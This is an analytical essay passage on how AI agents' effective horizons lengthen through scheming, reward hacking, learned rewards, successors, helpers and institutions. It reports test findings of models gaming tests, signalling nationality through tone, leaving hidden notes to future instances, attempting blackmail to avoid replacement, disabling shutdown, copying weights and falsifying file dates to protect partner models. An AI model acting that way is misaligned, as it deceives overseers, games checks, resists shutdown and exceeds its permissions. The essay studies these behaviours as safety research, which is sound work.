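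Carlsmith also considers goals that extend past the incentivized episode. A model might acquire such a goal because goals have no time limit by default. A station whose goal is to stay within its limit permanently may do just as well in training as one whose goal covers only five steps. Alternatively, training might produce a long-term goal because such a goal motivates good performance. A model whose goal is to have influence after training has a reason to score well now, so that its developers keep it and leave its goals unchanged.

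With a steady drain, a competent station scores the same on five-step training tasks whether its goal is long-term or short-term. With 8 or more units, the long-term station can build a panel and still complete the current task. With 5 to 7, it has too few units for the panel, so it sits idle to last as long as it can, which also completes the current task. With fewer than 5, both stations fail. Because the long-term goal never lowers the score, training doesn't select against it.

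Random shocks can create a conflict between the two goals. Suppose the station starts with 10 units in its store, and each step adds a random gain or loss with a standard deviation of one unit. If the station builds at once, it has about an 8% chance of being below zero at step 2 alone. If it stays idle, its chance of running out at any point in the five steps is under 2%. Training that rewards only the current task will therefore discourage building, and may weaken a long-term goal that leads the station to build.

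This correction could fail with a model that understands its situation. If the model knows that building during training would lead its developers to change its goals, it can sit idle during training and build later. Its training record would then match that of a model that cares only about the current task. Carlsmith worries about this kind of scheming, which requires much more understanding than Krueger's learners had.

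### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train agents on long tasks without giving them a reason to set up later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces an action based only on its immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets this score by judging how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.

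They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Acquiring a resource to misuse it later has the same structure.

A MONA agent provably has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path of cause and effect from the agent's action to what the agent is trying to increase. Later rewards don't count towards the score for the current action, so they aren't on any such path.

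In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had instructed the model to program badly at the start, which may have affected how it learned.

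In another experiment, the same model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide the case from its own summary. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. With one point for a correct decision and minus one for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. A second model that monitored the summaries gave average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the application didn't affect its results.

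A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the episode. The agent could collect two rewards by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box. Agents blocked the camera more often as the researchers increased the number of steps over which training counted rewards. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the behaviour appeared only at longer horizons. This matches the comparison between deadline and payback time for the station.

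The researchers note that with these intermediate horizons, as with a moving planning window, consequences beyond the horizon can indirectly influence the present action. If training counts rewards over the next few steps, each action depends on what the agent will do in those steps, and training shapes those later actions by rewards that come later still. They say this effect is hard to predict.

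### Whether approval brings the long horizon back

Approval can bring back long-term behaviour, and it is meant to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal long-term policy if the approval score equals the true long-term value of each action under an optimal plan. An overseer who wants the station to run for years would approve of building the panel, so even a station trained one step at a time would build it. If the overseer considered only the current five-step task, the station would have no reason to build it. Under MONA, the overseer therefore decides how much the agent should acquire for later.

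This removes the agent's reason to pursue long plans that the overseer doesn't understand, as long as the approval depends on the overseer's own predictions. In the loan experiment, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval score on how successful the copy's decision was. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because a useful hint now raised its score immediately.

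Other sources of approval lie in between. An overseer could use a prediction market to estimate how well an action will turn out, but traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve a hack. At the far end, an overseer who waits for the final result and uses it to reward each earlier action has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

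A MONA agent still has a reason to influence the approval it receives for the current action, for example by making a useless purchase sound prudent. The proof also doesn't cover goals the model acquired elsewhere, including goals that extend beyond the episode. When the camera experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. But that agent was following a simple learned habit, and a model that hid a long-term goal during training would be harder to correct.

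Selection can also undermine the method. If developers trained twenty agents with MONA and kept those with the best results after a year, they would be adding an outer loop like the one in Krueger's experiments. Each agent's training would be short-sighted, but the choice among agents would favour those that happened to invest. Developers could reduce this effect by comparing agents on approval instead of long-run results, although they would lose information about which agents work best.

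Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because it also prevents agents from learning good strategies that their overseers can't recognise. They expect it to be most useful when people can no longer judge either an agent's plans or the results. The loss may be smaller for a task that only requires staying within limits, since an ordinary plan may be enough.

### When a reward treats means as ends

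Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, which can unintentionally lengthen the system's horizon. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that people choose things partly for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A system that learns from this choice may conclude that the person enjoys vegetables.

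The same mistake can occur when people compare short recordings of an agent's behaviour. A common method assumes that people prefer the recording with the higher total reward. If they also consider how well things will go afterwards, they add the value of the last state, much as Pardo and colleagues do deliberately with bootstrapping. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps this way, with enough varied data, the method learns each state's long-term value and treats it as the reward.

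They show how harmful this can be with a three-state example. An agent in the common state earns 0 and, if it tries to move on, has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching an intermediate state. There it earns −1 per step and can either stay or move to the goal, which earns a large reward, say 100, and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and averages about 0.97 per step.

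Now suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for the intermediate state because people see it as progress. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on and starting again averages about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 1 point for the intermediate state would make the agent stay.

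The authors cite an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They expect similar trouble where the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and it is easy to stay in a promising intermediate state. However, their theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real systems.

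The agent's behavior also depends on how it uses the learned reward. If the common state has a value of 0, the long-term values in the example are about 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal. An agent that adds up these values over a long run will stay in the intermediate state and collect 97 at every step. An agent that looks only one step ahead will move to the goal, because 99 is more than 97. This is why MONA can safely use approval scores that reflect long-term value, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores may go wrong.

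Marklund and colleagues discuss progress towards goals more than stocks of resources, but the station could plausibly learn to value panels in the same way. Suppose people compare two recordings of its first five-step task. Both end with 5 units and no violation, but the station sits idle in the first and builds a panel in the second. People who expect more tasks will prefer the second. If the learning method assumes that they judged only those five steps, it will treat having a panel as good in itself.

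A station trained on that reward might build panels even in its last task, when they can no longer help it stay within its limit. A deadline would still stop it from collecting reward after step T. But resources would now be part of its goal, so it could have a reason to acquire more even if it already had enough to reach the deadline.

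## How successor agents extend the horizon

When an agent's task ends, another agent often takes over. It may be an updated model, a fresh copy of the first agent, or a program that the first agent built. If the first agent has a reason to provide for the next one, its own deadline no longer limits which resources it has reason to gather. Its goal may give it that reason by including how the successor does. An agent that doesn't care about its successor can also have such a reason, either because it builds a helper for its own protection or because it belongs to an institution that rewards members for maintaining something shared.

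### Concern for heirs

In 1974, the economist Robert Barro studied concern for successors in human families. He asked whether people become richer when a government cuts taxes and borrows the money instead, given that people with finite lives leave part of the debt for later generations to repay. *Debt Versus Tax Financing of Government Spending*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, explains his argument that parents who care enough about their children to leave them a bequest will also consider the taxes those children will owe. These parents save the tax cut and pass it on.

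The same reasoning extends to grandchildren. A parent who cares about a child's overall welfare indirectly cares about everything that contributes to it, including the welfare of the child's own children. Successive generations, each with a finite lifespan, can therefore plan like one person who lives forever.

Suppose each agent runs the station for a tenure of five steps, and the store passes from one agent to the next. Let u₁ be the success of the first tenure, u₂ that of the second, and so on. If each agent gives its successor's overall welfare a weight of 0.9, the first agent's welfare is

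W₁ = u₁ + 0.9 × W₂ = u₁ + 0.9u₂ + 0.81u₃ + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the effective horizon is ten tenures, or 50 steps, although no agent runs for more than five steps.

It matters whether the agent cares about its successor's overall welfare or only about its successor's tenure. The table uses a starting stock of 10 units, one point for each completed tenure, and the usual 6-unit solar panel.

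| What the first agent cares about | Value of sitting idle | Value of building at once |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tenure | 1 | 1 |
| Its own tenure and the next one | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Its successor's overall welfare | 1.9 | 10 |

Ten units cover two tenures, so an agent that looks only one successor ahead doesn't need a panel. Its successor starts with 5 units and also cares about the third tenure, but can no longer spare the units for the panel it needs. If the first agent cares about overall welfare, it builds the panel.

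That concern can also outweigh the agent's own assignment. Suppose building carries some chance of ruining every tenure, including the current one. The first agent prefers to build if that chance is below 81%, because 19% of 10 points equals the 1.9 it would get by sitting idle. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9, it would prefer to build only if the chance were below 1%.

Successors extend the first agent's horizon only as long as each one cares about the tenures after its own. If each successor has a 50% chance of caring about later tenures, the first agent's effective horizon falls from 50 steps to about 13.

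Barro's result also requires that parents leave something. A parent who plans no bequest may spend the tax cut. But agents that leave something can offset what others add or take away. If operators removed 3 units from the store at every handover to keep each agent's legacy small, an agent that had planned to leave 8 units might gather 11 so that 8 remained. Removing everything, including equipment, would prevent this, because nothing the agent gathered would reach its successor.

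Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, analyse games between families in which each short-lived player has the preferences of a player who lives forever. A successor can have its predecessor's preferences without its memories, so an agent that wants its plans to continue also has a reason to leave records or instructions.

### Helpers that outlast the task

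An agent that doesn't care what happens after its deadline may still create something that lasts beyond it. In 1956, Herbert Simon suggested designing agents as satisficers, which settle for any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because building a powerful sub-agent that chooses actions by their results is "a surefire way to satisfice". They make the point in passing without proving it, but the station shows how it could happen.

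Suppose the station has 10 units, its intake matches its use on average, and random shocks have a standard deviation of one unit per step. It needs a 95% chance of lasting 100 steps, but its reserve gives it only a 68% chance. It therefore creates a program whose goal is to make the stock as large as possible, and the program brings in an extra unit per step. The station is now almost certain to last 100 steps, by which time it holds about 110 units. If nobody stops the program, the station holds about 10,010 units by step 10,000, and the program still has a reason to collect more.

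The station's goal ranks all histories that stay in K until step 100 equally, so it gives the station no reason to make the program stop then. A timer could also fail and stop the program early. If the station maximizes its chance of success, even a one-in-a-million risk of this is enough reason to leave the timer out.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model can't represent the problem, because it scores only the state of each region when the agent halts. If a region's state does not affect the agent's score, the agent gets the same score whether a helper is about to spread across that region or switch itself off.

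The station could instead give the helper the same deadline as its own. If the clock is accurate, a helper that stops on time protects the station just as well. But if the station doubts the clock, it has reason to add a margin. In the earlier example, clock error called for five extra units in a ten-step task, so the station might tell its helper to continue until step 15. If that helper creates another and adds five more steps, and each later helper does the same, the tenth helper runs until step 60.

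A designer could add a terminal condition that nothing the agent started may still be running at the deadline. To enforce it, someone has to be able to trace what the agent started, including helpers that its helpers created.

Computer security offers some partial tools. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases for shared files, under which a computer's rights over a file lapse unless it renews them. Engineers have also developed credentials that a holder can restrict before passing them on but can't expand. If a system used both, and only the operators could renew access, a helper could not pass on access that lasted longer than its own.

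These tools control the access that the operators grant, but they don't recover money a helper has earned, delete copies it has placed on other people's computers, or cancel promises people have made to it. An agent whose helper acquires such things can meet every limit on its own holdings and still leave a great deal behind.

### Institutions with short-lived members

In game theory, a known end date can destroy cooperation. If two players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't earn a reward in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

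Overlapping lives can prevent this. Suppose ten agents maintain a shared store, each serving for ten terms. Their start dates are staggered, so one agent leaves and another joins every term. In each term, an agent can spend 1 point of effort on the store, which gives each of the ten members 0.3 points. Contributing helps the group, but the contributor gets back only 0.3 points.

The members follow a rule that everyone contributes except the agent in its last term. If anyone breaks the rule, all contributions stop for good. An agent in its ninth term can then expect the following.

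| Choice in the ninth term | Points in the ninth term | Points in the tenth term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Does not contribute | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The agent does better by contributing, even though it knows exactly when it will leave and doesn't care about anyone who comes later. In its tenth term it has nothing left to lose, so it stops contributing, as the rule allows. Jacques Crémer described this pattern in organisations in 1986, with older members making little effort while younger ones work.

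Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved the much more general result that in an organisation that continues forever, members with finite lives can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Members who punish a rule-breaker may need a reward for doing so, and in Kandori's construction they receive it after the rule-breaker has left, so that the rule-breaker can't share in it.

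The example also depends on the agents' terms overlapping. If all ten agents joined and left together, none would contribute in the tenth term, so none would have reason to contribute in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The same would happen with staggered agents if everyone knew the organisation's own last term. If the organisation might instead close after any term, the rule still works as long as the organisation's chance of continuing is at least about 30%. Members must also be able to find out who contributed, and newcomers must expect the rule to outlast them.

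An agent with a bounded constraint can be in the same position. Suppose it needs ten units to last ten steps, has eight, and can get the other two only from the shared store. If the other members shut out anyone who doesn't contribute, the agent must contribute to complete its own short task. The store may then grow for decades, although none of the agents maintaining it plans more than ten steps ahead. Limits on each agent's holdings would not stop this growth, because the wealth belongs to the institution.

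### Whose tenure counts

An agent whose goal covers only its own tenure has no reason to provide for anyone who comes later, unless someone rewards it for doing so. An idle station with such a goal succeeds completely if it finishes its five steps with nothing in the store, even if its successor fails at once. A designer might therefore consider such a goal a simple remedy, but it is difficult to give an agent this goal and ensure that the agent keeps it.

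An AI system's tenure may have no clear boundaries. Operators can pause a program, restart it from a saved state, or run twenty copies of it in turn. If each copy runs for five steps, the tenure is five steps when counted per copy and 100 when counted for the model as a whole. If this difference never mattered during training, training would not favor either interpretation.

Developers may also want agents to provide for their successors. A programming job can be too long for an agent to finish in one run, so a good agent leaves tested code and clear notes for the next agent. Training can encourage this deliberately by rewarding the first run for what the second achieves, whereas selection across episodes can favour such investment by accident. If developers score two five-step runs as a pair, an agent in the first run has a deadline of 10 steps.

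The wording of the constraint can have the same effect. "Keep the stock above zero while you are in charge" covers one tenure, but "keep the stock above zero until step 100" covers twenty tenures. An agent with the second instruction and 10 units must build the panel during its own five steps. Operators who need the station for 100 steps have good reason to use the second wording.

The operators could keep each goal short and require every agent to hand over a working panel or at least 8 units. But this terminal condition brings back the need for lasting supplies. Alternatively, they could keep the agents' horizons short by managing the long-term supply themselves and giving each agent only what it needs for its tenure.

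### Notes to future instances

In tests, language models have shown some behaviour that reaches past a single run, although the tests often prompted it. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing, describes several cases. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo gave no count in its summary and judged that these attempts would probably not have worked.

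In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary instruction to be a helpful, honest assistant. Anthropic attributes the findings largely but not entirely to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. It did not repeat these tests on the released model, but concluded from similar ones that the released model behaved roughly in line with other models in use. An instruction to achieve something at any cost already has no natural stopping point, so the notes are weak evidence about an agent whose goal ends with its task.

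In another test, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, pointed it to a file of notes on its previous efforts, and told it to continue. The model generally did, although it seldom began such an escape on its own. Anthropic attributes this to the model deferring too readily to its user, who in this case is a past instance of itself. If so, one run can extend its plans through the next without either caring about the other, because the later run treats the earlier one's notes as instructions.

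Another test bears on whether the model cared about having a successor that would pursue its goals. Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that a new AI system would soon replace it. Other emails suggested that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, and it did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

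An agent that cared only about achieving its goals should have welcomed a more capable successor with the same goals, so the high rate of blackmail doesn't fit that motive alone. But the rate was higher when the successor had different values, which suggests that the successor's goals made some difference. The prompt had told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the designers had left it only blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to decision-makers.

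### Models that keep other models running

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would protect another model. One model had to grade another's work or manage the files containing the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the first model did its job faithfully, the other would be shut down or deleted. Nobody told the first model to prevent this. It only learned how well the two had worked together, from a company file or a summary of its memories.

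*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected a partner model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, or copying its weights to another server. They did this even for partners that had cooperated poorly, but more often for those that had cooperated well. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97% of trials. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro was allowed to transfer only recent files, so it changed the date on the weights to make them qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue against the shutdown.

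Having a partner also made models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a partner and 1% of trials without one. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its partner would be left alone if Flash were shut down.

Kahn contrasts these results with research from Google DeepMind, which found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, who led the work on protecting partners, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language. The shared history may have acted as another kind of prompt, since it made the relationship part of the situation. Song's team doesn't know the cause, but suggests it could be role-play, imitation of training data, an overly broad idea of harm, or a real motive to preserve other models.

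None of these tasks required the other model to survive, so a bounded goal of grading accurately or moving the right files does not explain why the models protected it. Something else led them to affect what happened after their task ended, and a deadline in the assigned goal would not limit that influence. But the models were protecting existing partners, and this took only a few commands. The experiments did not test whether a model would build up resources for a successor, or whether it would do more if given a longer task.

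*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from later in 2026, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different rates when it reran that model with the same setup, so the 99.7% figure may not describe the model's current behavior.

More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The replication also followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%, but the mix of misbehaviours shifted. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, so a developer who checked only for that would have seen a large improvement, but behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

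The replication then replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rates for humans and AI partners did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems, or that they protect others because they see them as versions of themselves. If the models are instead reluctant to let their work harm anyone they have dealt with, that reluctance could extend to successors of any kind, including people.
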